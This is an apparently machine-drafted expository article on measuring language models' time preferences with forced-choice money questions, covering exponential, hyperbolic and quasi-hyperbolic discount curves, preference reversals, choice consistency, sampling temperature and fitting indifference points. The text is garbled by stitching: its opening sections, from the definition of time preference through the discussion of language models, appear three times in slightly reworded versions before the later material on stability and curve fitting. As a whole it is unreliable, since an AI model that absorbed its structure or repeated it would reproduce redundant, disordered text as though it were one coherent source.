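# Measuring time preferences in language models with forced-choice questions

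## What is a time preference, and what would make it stable?

A time preference is the degree to which an agent's valuation of an outcome depends on when the outcome arrives. Economists and psychologists usually measure it in people by asking questions about money, such as whether they would rather have 100 dollars now or 115 dollars in two months. By varying the amounts and delays over many questions, a researcher can estimate the premium a person demands for waiting. In the last few years, researchers have begun to put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these models for advice about saving and spending, and companies are starting to let them make decisions with long-term consequences, so it matters how they weigh sooner outcomes against later ones. But their answers often conflict. A model that picks the 115 dollars may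 pick the 100 when someone repeats the question or reverses the order of the options, which makes it unclear whether the model has a preference to measure.

### The sooner and the later reward

In the standard question, the respondent must choose either a smaller, earlier reward or a larger, later one (a forced choice). In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) call such experiments "money earlier or later" and found them in more than 60 percent of the empirical papers on discounting that they surveyed.

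The question rests on a simple model of the chooser. Each option has a reward r and a delay t. The chooser multiplies each reward by a weight D(t) and takes the option with the higher product. The weight equals 1 for an immediate reward and normally shrinks as the delay grows. The discount curve plots D against delay, showing the present value of one dollar at each delay. If someone values 115 dollars in two months the same as 100 dollars now, their D(2) is 100/115, or about 0.87. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule unchanged to language models and treats the shape of D as an open empirical question.

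Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence. A question about money cannot separate the two, since a respondent who takes 100 dollars now over 115 dollars later may be impatient or may doubt that the 115 will come. A discount curve built from such answers therefore measures time preference only in the broad sense of time discounting.

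### Three discount curves

The oldest form, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, is exponential:

D(t) = δᵗ

Here δ, the discount factor, is the share of value that survives one period of delay. With δ = 0.95 a month, a reward loses 5 percent of its remaining value with each month of delay, whether the first or the fiftieth. Economists often write δ as 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the discount rate per period. Samuelson did not claim that people behave this way. Frederick and colleagues recount that the model became popular largely because it was simple and resembled the compound interest formula.

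Psychologists tend to prefer a hyperbola:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The single parameter k sets the steepness of the curve. A reward falls to half its value at a delay of 1/k, so with k = 0.1 per month the first halving takes ten months and the second takes another twenty. On an exponential curve, every halving takes equally long. The hyperbolic discount rate is k/(1+kt), which is 10 percent a month at the start and about 4.5 percent a month after a year. People's answers often imply a similarly declining rate. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler, described by Frederick and colleagues, the median respondent wanted 20 dollars in a month, 50 in a year or 100 in ten years in place of 15 dollars now, which implies annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

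Behavioral economists mostly use a third form, the quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta curve:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later t

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of every delayed reward once, however long the delay, while δ discounts it for each period of delay, as in the exponential curve. When β is 1, the curve is exponential. Cohen and colleagues plot an example with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957. A reward one period away is then worth 0.67 of an immediate one, but each further period reduces its value by only 4.3 percent.

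### A preference that reverses

Two of these shapes allow a chooser to change its preference without learning anything new. For example, the hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 a month values 115 dollars in two months at 115/1.2 = 95.8 dollars today, so it prefers 100 dollars now. If both rewards are delayed by a further year, the sooner one is worth 100/2.2 = 45.5 dollars today and the later one 115/2.4 = 47.9, so the chooser prefers the later one. As that year passes, it will switch to the sooner reward when the 100 dollars is three and a third months away, the point at which the two values are equal.

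An exponential chooser cannot do this. If the sooner reward is s months away, the chooser compares 100 × δˢ with 115 × δˢ × δ². The factor δˢ cancels, which leaves 100 against 115 × δ² whatever the value of s. The chooser therefore always waits if δ is above about 0.933 and never waits if it is below. The table shows the example for one curve of each kind, with a period of one month.

| Curve | 100 now | 115 in 2 months | 100 in 12 months | 115 in 14 months |
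|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 | **103.8** | 54.0 | **56.1** |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | **100** | 95.8 | 45.5 | **47.9** |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.957 | **100** | 73.7 | 41.3 | **43.5** |

*Present values in dollars; the preferred option of each pair in bold.*

The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when the 100 dollars becomes immediate. Until then, β multiplies the value of both options, so it doesn't affect which one the chooser prefers.

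The exponential result assumes that the chooser applies the same δ on both occasions. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone who discounts at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow can also reverse, even though both curves are exponential. This may seem like a technicality for a person, but a language model's rate might shift from one prompt to the next, so its choices could reverse in this way.

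### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

Economists call the reversal in the table time inconsistency, which means that a preference between two dated rewards flips as both dates come nearer. People show it with real goods. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which participants chose a snack a week ahead, then unexpectedly got to choose again when it was time to eat. They picked an unhealthy snack 51 percent of the time in advance and 83 percent of the time on the spot. Most money experiments instead ask about near and distant pairs in one session. They assume that a respondent who prefers the distant 115 dollars today would switch to the earlier reward when its date arrived. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, considers repeating the question on the later date a more direct test, though it costs more.

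Choice consistency, unlike time consistency, means agreement among answers to repeated, reordered or logically related questions. A time-inconsistent agent can be fully choice-consistent. The hyperbolic chooser, for example, has a well-defined discount curve, though not an exponential one. If it answered the same thousand questions twice, in different orders, k = 0.1 would predict every answer, including the reversals. It would never accept 115 dollars in two months and then turn down 125 dollars at the same date.

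An agent who tosses a coin for every question accepts the later reward half the time, whether the premium is one dollar or ten thousand. Researchers locate a point on the curve by finding the indifference point, the later amount at which the agent chooses the two options equally often. For the coin-tosser every amount qualifies, so the agent has no discount curve, exponential or hyperbolic. Curve-fitting software may still return a value of k for such data, but that value doesn't describe a time preference.

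Random answers can also look like hyperbolic discounting. If we ask each question only once, a model that answers at random will, a quarter of the time, choose the 100 dollars now in one question and the 115 dollars in fourteen months in the other, which is the hyperbolic pattern. It will show the reverse pattern another quarter of the time. Distinguishing hyperbolic discounting from random answers requires asking each question repeatedly.

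### What changes when the subject is a language model

Money questions are an imperfect measure of time preferences even in people. Cohen and colleagues object that people can save and borrow, so the date of a payment need not be the date of consumption. Choices between payments would reveal a preference for earlier or later consumption only in someone who spent each payment as soon as it arrived. A language model consumes nothing, receives no payment and does not wait through the delay. For human subjects, Cheung cites meta-analyses in which hypothetical and paid rewards gave similar estimates of impatience and present bias. But those subjects had waited for real money before and had spent it, and I see no way to extend the finding to a language model, which has done neither.

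## What is a time preference, and what would make it stable?

A time preference is how much the value an agent places on an outcome depends on when the outcome arrives. Economists and psychologists usually measure it in people with questions about money, such as whether they would rather have 100 dollars now or 115 dollars in two months. It takes many such questions, with different amounts and delays, to estimate how much extra a person demands for waiting. In the last few years, researchers have begun to ask the same questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It matters whether these models favor sooner or later outcomes, because people ask them for advice about saving and spending, and companies are starting to let them make decisions with long-term consequences. But the models' answers often conflict. A model that picks the 115 dollars may pick the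 100 when someone asks again or swaps the order of the options, and then it is unclear whether there is any preference to measure.

### The sooner and the later reward

The standard question asks the respondent to choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, with no other answer allowed (a forced choice). In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) call experiments that use such questions "money earlier or later" and found them in more than 60 percent of the empirical papers on discounting that they surveyed.

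The question rests on a simple model of choice in which each option has a reward r and a delay t. The chooser multiplies each reward by a weight D(t) and takes the option with the higher product. D(t) equals 1 for an immediate reward and normally shrinks as the delay grows. The discount curve plots D against delay, showing the present value of one dollar at each delay. If 115 dollars in two months is worth exactly 100 dollars now to someone, their D(2) is 100/115, or about 0.87. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule unchanged to language models and treats the shape of D as an open empirical question.

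"Time preference" has a narrow and a broad sense. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use the term only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence. A question about money cannot separate the two, since a respondent who takes the 100 dollars may be impatient or may doubt that the 115 will come. A discount curve built from such answers therefore measures time preference only in the broad sense, that is, time discounting.

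### Three discount curves

The oldest form, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, is exponential:

D(t) = δᵗ

Here the discount factor δ is the share of value that survives one period of delay. If δ is 0.95 per month, a reward loses 5 percent of its remaining value with each month of delay, whether it is the first month or the fiftieth. Economists often write δ as 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the discount rate per period. Samuelson did not claim that people behave this way. Frederick and colleagues recount that the model became popular largely because it was simple and looked like the compound interest formula.

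Psychologists tend to prefer a hyperbola:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The single parameter k sets the steepness of the curve. A reward falls to half its value at a delay of 1/k, so with k = 0.1 a month the first halving takes ten months. The next halving takes another twenty, whereas on an exponential curve every halving takes equally long. The discount rate is k/(1+kt), which falls from 10 percent a month at the start to about 4.5 percent a month after a year. Human answers often show a similar decline. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted 20 dollars in a month, 50 in a year or 100 in ten years in place of 15 dollars now. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

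Behavioral economists mostly use the quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta curve:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later t

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of any delayed reward once, however long the delay, while δ discounts the reward for each period of delay, as in the exponential curve. Cohen and colleagues plot an example with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957. A reward one period away is then worth 0.67 of an immediate one, but each further period removes only 4.3 percent of the remaining value. When β is 1, the curve is exponential.

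### A preference that reverses

The shapes matter because a chooser with a hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic curve can switch from one reward to the other without learning anything new. The hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 a month values 115 dollars in two months at 115/1.2 = 95.8 dollars today, so it prefers 100 dollars today. If both rewards are delayed by a further year, the 100 dollars is worth 100/2.2 = 45.5 dollars today and the 115 dollars is worth 115/2.4 = 47.9, so the chooser prefers the 115 dollars. As that year passes, the chooser will switch to the 100 dollars. The switch comes when the 100 dollars is three and a third months away, where the two values are equal.

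An exponential chooser cannot do this. If the sooner reward is s months away, the chooser compares 100 × δˢ with 115 × δˢ × δ². The factor δˢ cancels, which leaves 100 against 115 × δ² for any s. The chooser therefore waits at every distance if δ is above about 0.933, and never waits if δ is below that. The table shows this example for one curve of each kind, counting each period as a month.

| Curve | 100 now | 115 in 2 months | 100 in 12 months | 115 in 14 months |
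|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 | **103.8** | 54.0 | **56.1** |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | **100** | 95.8 | 45.5 | **47.9** |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.957 | **100** | 73.7 | 41.3 | **43.5** |

*Present values in dollars, with the preferred option of each pair in bold.*

The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when the 100 dollars becomes immediate, because until then β multiplies the value of both options and cancels out.

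The exponential result holds only if the chooser applies the same δ on both occasions. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone who discounts at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow can also reverse their preference, even though both curves are exponential. This may matter more for language models than for people, because a model's discount rate might shift from one prompt to the next.

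### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

Economists call the reversal in the table time inconsistency, meaning that a preference between two dated rewards flips as both dates come nearer. People show it with real goods. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which participants chose a snack a week ahead and then, when it was time to eat, unexpectedly got to choose again. They picked an unhealthy snack 51 percent of the time in advance and 83 percent of the time on the spot. Most money experiments instead ask about near and distant pairs in one session, and assume that a respondent who today prefers the distant 115 dollars would switch when the day arrived. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, regards repeating the question on the later date as the more direct test, though it is harder to run.

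Choice consistency is agreement among answers to repeated, reordered or logically related questions. A time-inconsistent agent can be fully choice-consistent. If the hyperbolic chooser answers a thousand questions, then answers them again in a different order, k = 0.1 predicts every answer, including the reversals. This chooser will never accept 115 dollars in two months and then turn down 125 dollars at the same date. Its discount curve is well defined but not exponential.

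An agent that tosses a coin for every question accepts the later reward half the time, whether the premium is one dollar or ten thousand. Researchers locate a point on a discount curve by finding the indifference point, the later amount at which respondents choose the two options equally often. For the coin-tosser, every amount qualifies, so it has no curve, and asking whether it discounts exponentially or hyperbolically makes no sense. Curve-fitting software may still return a value of k for its answers, but that value doesn't describe a time preference.

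If each question is asked only once, the two conditions are easy to confuse. A model that chooses by coin toss will take both the 100 dollars now and the 115 dollars in fourteen months a quarter of the time, which is the hyperbolic pattern, and will show the opposite pattern another quarter of the time. Distinguishing hyperbolic discounting from random answers requires asking each question repeatedly.

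### What changes when the subject is a language model

Money questions are an imperfect measure of time preferences even in people. Cohen and colleagues object that people save and borrow, so they may not consume a payment on the date they receive it. A language model is not paid, does not wait through the delay, and consumes nothing. Cheung cites meta-analyses of human subjects in which using hypothetical rather than real money made no difference to estimates of impatience or present bias. But those subjects had waited for and spent real money before, so the finding is a poor guide to language models, which have done neither.

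It is also unclear whose preference an answer expresses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ask the model which of two outcomes it would prefer. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) instead uses prompts from a user who has been offered money now or later and wants to know which to choose, so even in the scenario the money would not go to the model.

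Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave several models a list of eight questions in which a payment due in one week fell from 20 cents to 13, against a constant 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question the model would switch to waiting. DeepSeek answered question 7 on one occasion and question 5 on another. The first answer implies a required premium of 33 to 43 percent for waiting the extra three weeks, and the second implies 18 to 25 percent. When pressed for an explanation, DeepSeek wrote that it had no sense of time or use for money, and that its answer was an estimate of what people commonly choose. This explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, since the model generates explanations the same way it generates everything else, but the difference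 between the two answers is evident without it.

Some variation of this kind comes from the way language models generate answers. Given a prompt that ends by asking for "A" or "B", a model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely continuations. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so a model that puts 51 percent on the later reward gives the same answer as a model that puts 99 percent on it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask most questions ten times at a temperature of 1.0 and record the share of answers that go each way. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the underlying probability. If the true probability of choosing the later reward is 70 percent, five or fewer of the ten answers will favor it in about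 15 percent of runs.

Variable answers can still come from orderly values. Mazeika and colleagues use a model in which the value of each option fluctuates around a mean μ with a spread σ, so that

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When two options are far apart in value the better one nearly always wins, and when they are close the answers split. Suppose the hyperbolic chooser from the table has a spread of 5 dollars around each present value. It will then pick the 115 dollars about 28 percent of the time when the alternative is 100 dollars now, and about 64 percent of the time when both dates are a year further off. Its individual answers contradict one another constantly, and yet the probabilities carry the curve.

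### What a stable preference would be

For a language model, a stable time preference is a regular pattern in choice probabilities. The probability of choosing the later reward should rise as the later amount grows and fall as the delay lengthens, or at least never move in the opposite direction. It should stay the same when the prompt changes without changing the decision, for instance when the options swap positions or their labels change from letters to numbers.

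Both halves are necessary. Rewording the questions does not affect a model that answers by coin toss, or one that always waits, whose answers show only that its indifference point lies outside the range of amounts offered. Real models fail the first half too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fits a surface to the share of later choices across delays and premiums, and reports that for most models, including several reasoning models, the share does not rise with the premium and fall with the delay as discounting requires.

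## What is a time preference, and what would make it stable?

A time preference is the degree to which an agent's valuation of an outcome depends on when the outcome arrives. Economists and psychologists usually measure it in people by asking questions such as "Would you rather have 100 dollars now or 115 dollars in two months?" From many answers, with different amounts and delays, a researcher can estimate how much extra money a person requires to wait. In the last few years, researchers have begun to put the same questions to large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these models for advice about saving and spending, and companies are starting to let them make decisions with long-run consequences, so it matters whether they favor sooner or later outcomes. But their answers often conflict. A model that picks the 115 dollars may pick the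 100 when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the options, and then it is unclear whether there is any preference to measure.

### The sooner and the later reward

In the standard question, the respondent must choose either a smaller, earlier reward or a larger, later one (a forced choice). Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, call these experiments "money earlier or later" and found them in more than 60 percent of the empirical papers on discounting that they surveyed.

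The question relies on a simple model of the chooser. Each option has a reward r and a delay t. The chooser multiplies the reward by a weight D(t), which equals 1 for an immediate reward and normally shrinks as the delay grows, and takes the option with the higher product. The discount curve plots D against delay, showing the present value of one dollar received after each delay. If 115 dollars in two months is worth exactly 100 dollars now to someone, their D(2) is 100/115, or about 0.87. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule unchanged to language models and treats the shape of D as an open empirical question.

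*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence. A question about money cannot separate the two, since a respondent who takes 100 dollars now over 115 later may be impatient or may doubt that the 115 will come. A discount curve built from such answers therefore measures time preference only in the broad sense of time discounting.

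### Three discount curves

The oldest form, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, is exponential:

D(t) = δᵗ

Here δ, the discount factor, is the share of a reward's value that remains after one period of delay. With δ = 0.95 a month, a reward loses 5 percent of its remaining value with each month of delay, from the first to the fiftieth. Economists often write δ as 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is the discount rate per period. Samuelson did not claim that people discount this way. According to Frederick and colleagues, the model became popular largely because it was simple and resembled the compound interest formula.

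Psychologists tend to prefer a hyperbola:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The single parameter k sets the steepness. A reward falls to half its value at a delay of 1/k, so with k = 0.1 a month it halves in ten months, then takes another twenty to fall to a quarter. On an exponential curve, every halving takes equally long. The discount rate on the hyperbola is k/(1+kt), which falls from 10 percent a month at the start to about 4.5 percent a month after a year. Human answers often show a similar decline. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted 20 dollars in a month, 50 in a year or 100 in ten years in place of 15 dollars now, which implies annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

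Behavioral economists mostly use the quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta curve:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later t

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of every delayed reward once, however long the delay, while δ discounts each period of delay, as in the exponential curve. Cohen and colleagues plot an example with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957. A reward one period away is then worth 0.67 of an immediate one, but each further period removes only 4.3 percent of the remaining value. When β is 1, the curve is exponential.

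### A preference that reverses

The shapes matter because a chooser with a hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic curve can reverse a preference without learning anything new. For a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 a month, the 115 dollars in two months is worth 115/1.2 = 95.8 dollars today, so the chooser prefers the 100 dollars now. If both dates are a year later, the sooner reward is worth 100/2.2 = 45.5 dollars and the later one 115/2.4 = 47.9 dollars, so the chooser prefers the later reward. As the year passes, the chooser will therefore switch to the sooner reward. The switch comes when the 100 dollars is three and a third months away, the point at which the two values are equal.

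An exponential chooser cannot do this. If the sooner reward is s months away, the chooser compares 100 × δˢ with 115 × δˢ × δ². The factor δˢ cancels, which leaves 100 against 115 × δ² for any s. The chooser therefore waits at every distance if δ is above about 0.933, and never waits if δ is below that. The table shows this example for one curve of each kind, counting each period as a month.

| Curve | 100 now | 115 in 2 months | 100 in 12 months | 115 in 14 months |
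|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 | **103.8** | 54.0 | **56.1** |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | **100** | 95.8 | 45.5 | **47.9** |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.957 | **100** | 73.7 | 41.3 | **43.5** |

*Present values in dollars, with the preferred option of each pair in bold.*

The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when the 100 dollars becomes immediate, because until then β reduces the value of both options by the same factor and so doesn't affect the choice.

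The exponential result holds only if the chooser applies the same δ on both occasions. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone who discounts exponentially today and tomorrow, but at a different rate each day, can also reverse their preference. This may matter more for a language model than for a person, because the model's rate might shift from one prompt to the next.

### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

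Economists call the reversal in the table time inconsistency, meaning that a preference between two dated rewards flips as both dates come nearer. People show it with real goods. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which participants chose a snack a week ahead and then unexpectedly got to choose again when it was time to eat. They picked an unhealthy snack 51 percent of the time in advance and 83 percent on the spot. Most money experiments instead ask about near and distant pairs in one session, and assume that a respondent who now prefers the 115 dollars in the distant pair would switch when the day arrived. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, regards repeating the question on the later date as a more direct test, though harder to run.

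Choice consistency, as distinct from time consistency, means agreement among answers to repeated, reordered or logically related questions. A time-inconsistent agent can be fully choice-consistent, because all its answers can follow a single discount curve that isn't exponential. If the hyperbolic chooser answers a thousand questions and then answers them again in a different order, k = 0.1 predicts every answer, including the reversals. The chooser will also never accept 115 dollars in two months and then turn down 125 dollars at the same date over the same alternative.

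An agent that tosses a coin for every question accepts the later reward half the time, whether the premium is one dollar or ten thousand. Researchers locate a point on the discount curve by finding the indifference point, the later amount at which respondents choose the two options equally often. For the coin-tosser, every amount is an indifference point. Curve-fitting software may still return a value of k for such data, but that value doesn't describe how the agent discounts. The agent has no discount curve, so it makes no sense to ask whether the curve is exponential or hyperbolic.

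Researchers have to ask each question repeatedly to distinguish hyperbolic discounting from random answering. A model that picks each answer by coin toss will choose the 100 dollars now in one question and the 115 dollars in fourteen months in the other a quarter of the time, which is the hyperbolic pattern. It will show the opposite pattern another quarter of the time.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

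Money questions are an imperfect measure of time preference even for people. Cohen and colleagues object that receiving a payment on some date is not the same as consuming it on that date, since people save and borrow. A language model consumes nothing, is not paid, and does not wait through the two months. Cheung cites meta-analyses of studies with human subjects in which using hypothetical rather than real money made no difference to estimates of impatience or present bias. But those subjects had waited for real money before and had spent it, so the finding is a poor guide to a language model, which has done neither.

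It is also unclear whose preference an answer expresses. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ask the model which of two outcomes it would prefer. In the prompts used in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a user who has been offered money now or later wants to know which to choose, so the money is not even nominally the model's.

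*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a small exercise that shows how much a model's answers can vary. The researchers gave several models a list of eight questions in which a payment due in one week fell from 20 cents to 13, against a constant 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question the model would switch to waiting. DeepSeek chose question 7 on one occasion and question 5 on another. Switching at question 7 implies a required premium of 33 to 43 percent for the extra three weeks, while switching at question 5 implies 18 to 25 percent. When pressed for an explanation, DeepSeek produced text stating that it had no sense of time or use for money and that its answer was an estimate of what people commonly choose. That text is weak evidence about how the answer came about, since the model generates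 explanations the same way it generates everything else.

Some of this variation comes from the way language models produce answers. Given a prompt that ends by asking for "A" or "B", a model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely continuations come up. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one, so a model that gives the later reward a 51 percent probability answers the same way as one that gives it 99 percent. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask most questions ten times at a temperature of 1.0 and record the share of answers that go each way. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the underlying probability. If the true probability of choosing the later reward is 70 percent, five or fewer of the ten answers will favor it in about 15 percent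 of runs.

Variable answers can still come from orderly values. Mazeika and colleagues use a model in which the value of each option fluctuates around a mean μ with a spread σ, so that

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When two options are far apart in value the better one nearly always wins, and when they are close the answers split. Suppose the hyperbolic chooser from the table has a spread of 5 dollars around each present value. It will then pick the 115 dollars about 28 percent of the time when the alternative is 100 dollars now, and about 64 percent of the time when both dates are a year further off. Its individual answers contradict one another constantly, and yet the probabilities carry the curve.

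### What a stable preference would be

For a language model, a stable time preference is a regular pattern in choice probabilities. The probability of choosing the later reward should rise as the later amount grows and fall as the delay lengthens, or at least never move in the opposite direction. It should also stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect the decision, such as reversing the order of the options or labeling them with numbers instead of letters.

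Consistency under such changes is not enough to show a time preference. Rewording does not affect a model that chooses at random, or one that always waits, whose answers show only that its indifference point lies outside the range of amounts offered. A model's choices must also respond to amount and delay. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) maps the share of later choices against the delay and the premium for waiting. For most of the models, including several reasoning models, the fitted surface does not rise with the premium and fall with the delay as discounting requires.

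A stable preference should also respond to changes in the decision itself. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a small Qwen3 model 20,000 dollars in six months or a larger sum, from 100,000 to 500,000 dollars, in ten years. With no deadline in the prompt, the model kept the same preference when the options swapped places. With a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet, the model still picked the ten-year sum 47 to 53 percent of the time, and the size of that sum made almost no difference.

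Which changes to a question count as irrelevant depends partly on theory. Under the rule that value equals D(t) times r, multiplying both amounts by ten should not change the choice. The Qwen3 steering experiments vary the amounts while keeping their ratio fixed, to separate the effect of proportions from the effect of particular dollar figures. People, however, do respond to scale. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between 15 dollars now and 60 in a year, and between 3,000 now and 4,000 in a year, which puts their annual discount rate at 139 percent for the small sum and 29 percent for the large one. A model that discounts small sums more steeply every time has a preference that depends on scale. The effect counts as instability only if it appears in some repetitions and not in others.

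## How do forced-choice questions produce a discount curve?

A single answer to a money question sets a bound on the model's indifference point. If a model takes 1,000 dollars now over 1,500 dollars in a year, its indifference point for a one-year delay is probably above 1,500. To find the point, a researcher varies the later amount until the model's choice changes, then repeats this at other delays to get a curve. A small part of *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, uses this method, which is simple enough to repeat by hand.

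### From answers to an indifference point

The sooner option is always 1,000 dollars now. The later option is m times that amount in n months, where m ranges from 0.5 to 30 (500 to 30,000 dollars) and n from 1 to 60. When m is below 1, the later option pays less than the sooner one, so a model that chooses it either prefers delay for its own sake or is not responding to the amounts.

Using the paper's general template for preference questions, the researchers present two outcomes as "Option A" and "Option B", ask the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only the letter. They ask about each pair ten times in each order and pool the 20 answers, so a model that always replies "A" scores 50 percent instead of seeming to strongly prefer whichever outcome came first.

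It is unclear how closely the discounting experiment followed this template. The appendix gives sampling settings only for "most of the experiments". Neither the February 2025 version nor the one Mazeika and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives the wording of the dated offers, the full list of delays and multiples, or the number of answers per offer. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these in the released code.

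At each delay, the share of later choices should climb from near 0 to near 1 as the offer grows. The researchers fit a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve, to these choices. A common form is

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln m − ln M)))

Here M is the multiple at which the model picks each option half the time, and b sets how abruptly it switches. Using the logarithm of m means that doubling the offer counts the same anywhere on the scale. (The paper doesn't specify whether its own function uses m or the logarithm.)

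Suppose a model gives these answers at a delay of 12 months:

| Offer in 12 months (dollars) | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later choices out of 20 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

*Invented data for illustration.*

The best-fitting curve has M of about 1.6 and b of about 5, which puts the indifference point at about 1,600 dollars. The model was never offered that amount. The estimate is interpolated between 1,500 dollars, where the model chose the later option 8 times, and 2,000 dollars, where it did so 15 times. Even with 120 answers, the estimate is fairly imprecise. If the answers are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for M is about 1.4 to 1.8.

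### From indifference points to a curve

The reciprocal of M(n) is the present value of one dollar due in n months, so this model's discount curve passes through 1/1.6 = 0.625 at 12 months. The hyperbola 1/(1 + kn) passes through this point when 1 + 12k = 1.6, so k is 0.05 a month. The exponential curve exp(−rn) passes through it when r is ln(1.6)/12, or 3.9 percent a month. The two curves agree at zero and 12 months but give different indifference points at other delays.

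| Delay in months | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M if hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 2.80 | 4.0 |
| M if exponential, r = 0.039 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 10.5 |

At six months, the hyperbolic and exponential predictions differ by about 35 dollars, which is too little to detect with 20 answers per offer. At 60 months, the hyperbolic chooser would require 4,000 dollars to wait, and the exponential one about 10,500.

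With indifference points at many delays, no one-parameter curve will pass through all of them. Mazeika and colleagues fit both an exponential and a hyperbola to each model's points and compare them by mean absolute error, the average vertical distance between the fitted curve and the points. For GPT-4o, the hyperbola came much closer. If a chooser is exactly hyperbolic with k = 0.05 and is measured without error at the six delays in the table, the hyperbola has an error of zero and the best exponential, with r near 0.033, has an error of about 0.046. If the delays are instead 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, the best exponential has an error of only about 0.01. That is small compared with the sampling error in the invented data, which at 12 months alone puts the present value anywhere from 0.55 to 0.70, so an experiment that stopped at a year would have little chance of telling the two forms apart.

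Fitting in two stages also discards information, because the discount curve uses M at each delay but not b, which describes how sharply choices switch. One model might switch abruptly at 1,600 dollars, while another shifts gradually from mostly sooner to mostly later choices between 500 and 5,000. If their midpoints match, both models get the same curve, even though the first has a much better-defined preference.

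### Limits set by the amounts

The experiment can't locate indifference points above 30, the largest multiple offered. A model that discounts exponentially at 10 percent a month will wait more than 34 months only for more than 30 times the money, so at those delays it will take the 1,000 dollars at every amount tested. These identical choices are a censored response. They show that M is above 30, but the logistic fit can't estimate its value because the model never switches.

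How the researcher handles such runs can affect the shape of the curve. Dropping them removes the long delays, which best separate the two forms. Entering 30 for each of them makes the curve level off at 1/30, or 0.033, which resembles the slow tail of a hyperbola even though the chooser is exponential. A better method is to fit all the answers together and treat each censored run as evidence that M exceeds 30. The paper does not describe how it treats these runs, except that it leaves out models whose answers do not produce consistent curves.

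The spacing of the amounts matters most at short delays. With k = 0.05 per month, the indifference point at one month is 1,050 dollars. If the offers jump from 1,000 to 1,500 dollars and the model switches cleanly between them, k could be anything from 0 to 0.5. At 12 months, a clean switch between 1,500 and 2,000 dollars narrows k to between 0.042 and 0.083, still a factor of two. Some randomness in the answers helps, because an offer that splits them 8 to 12 must be close to the indifference point.

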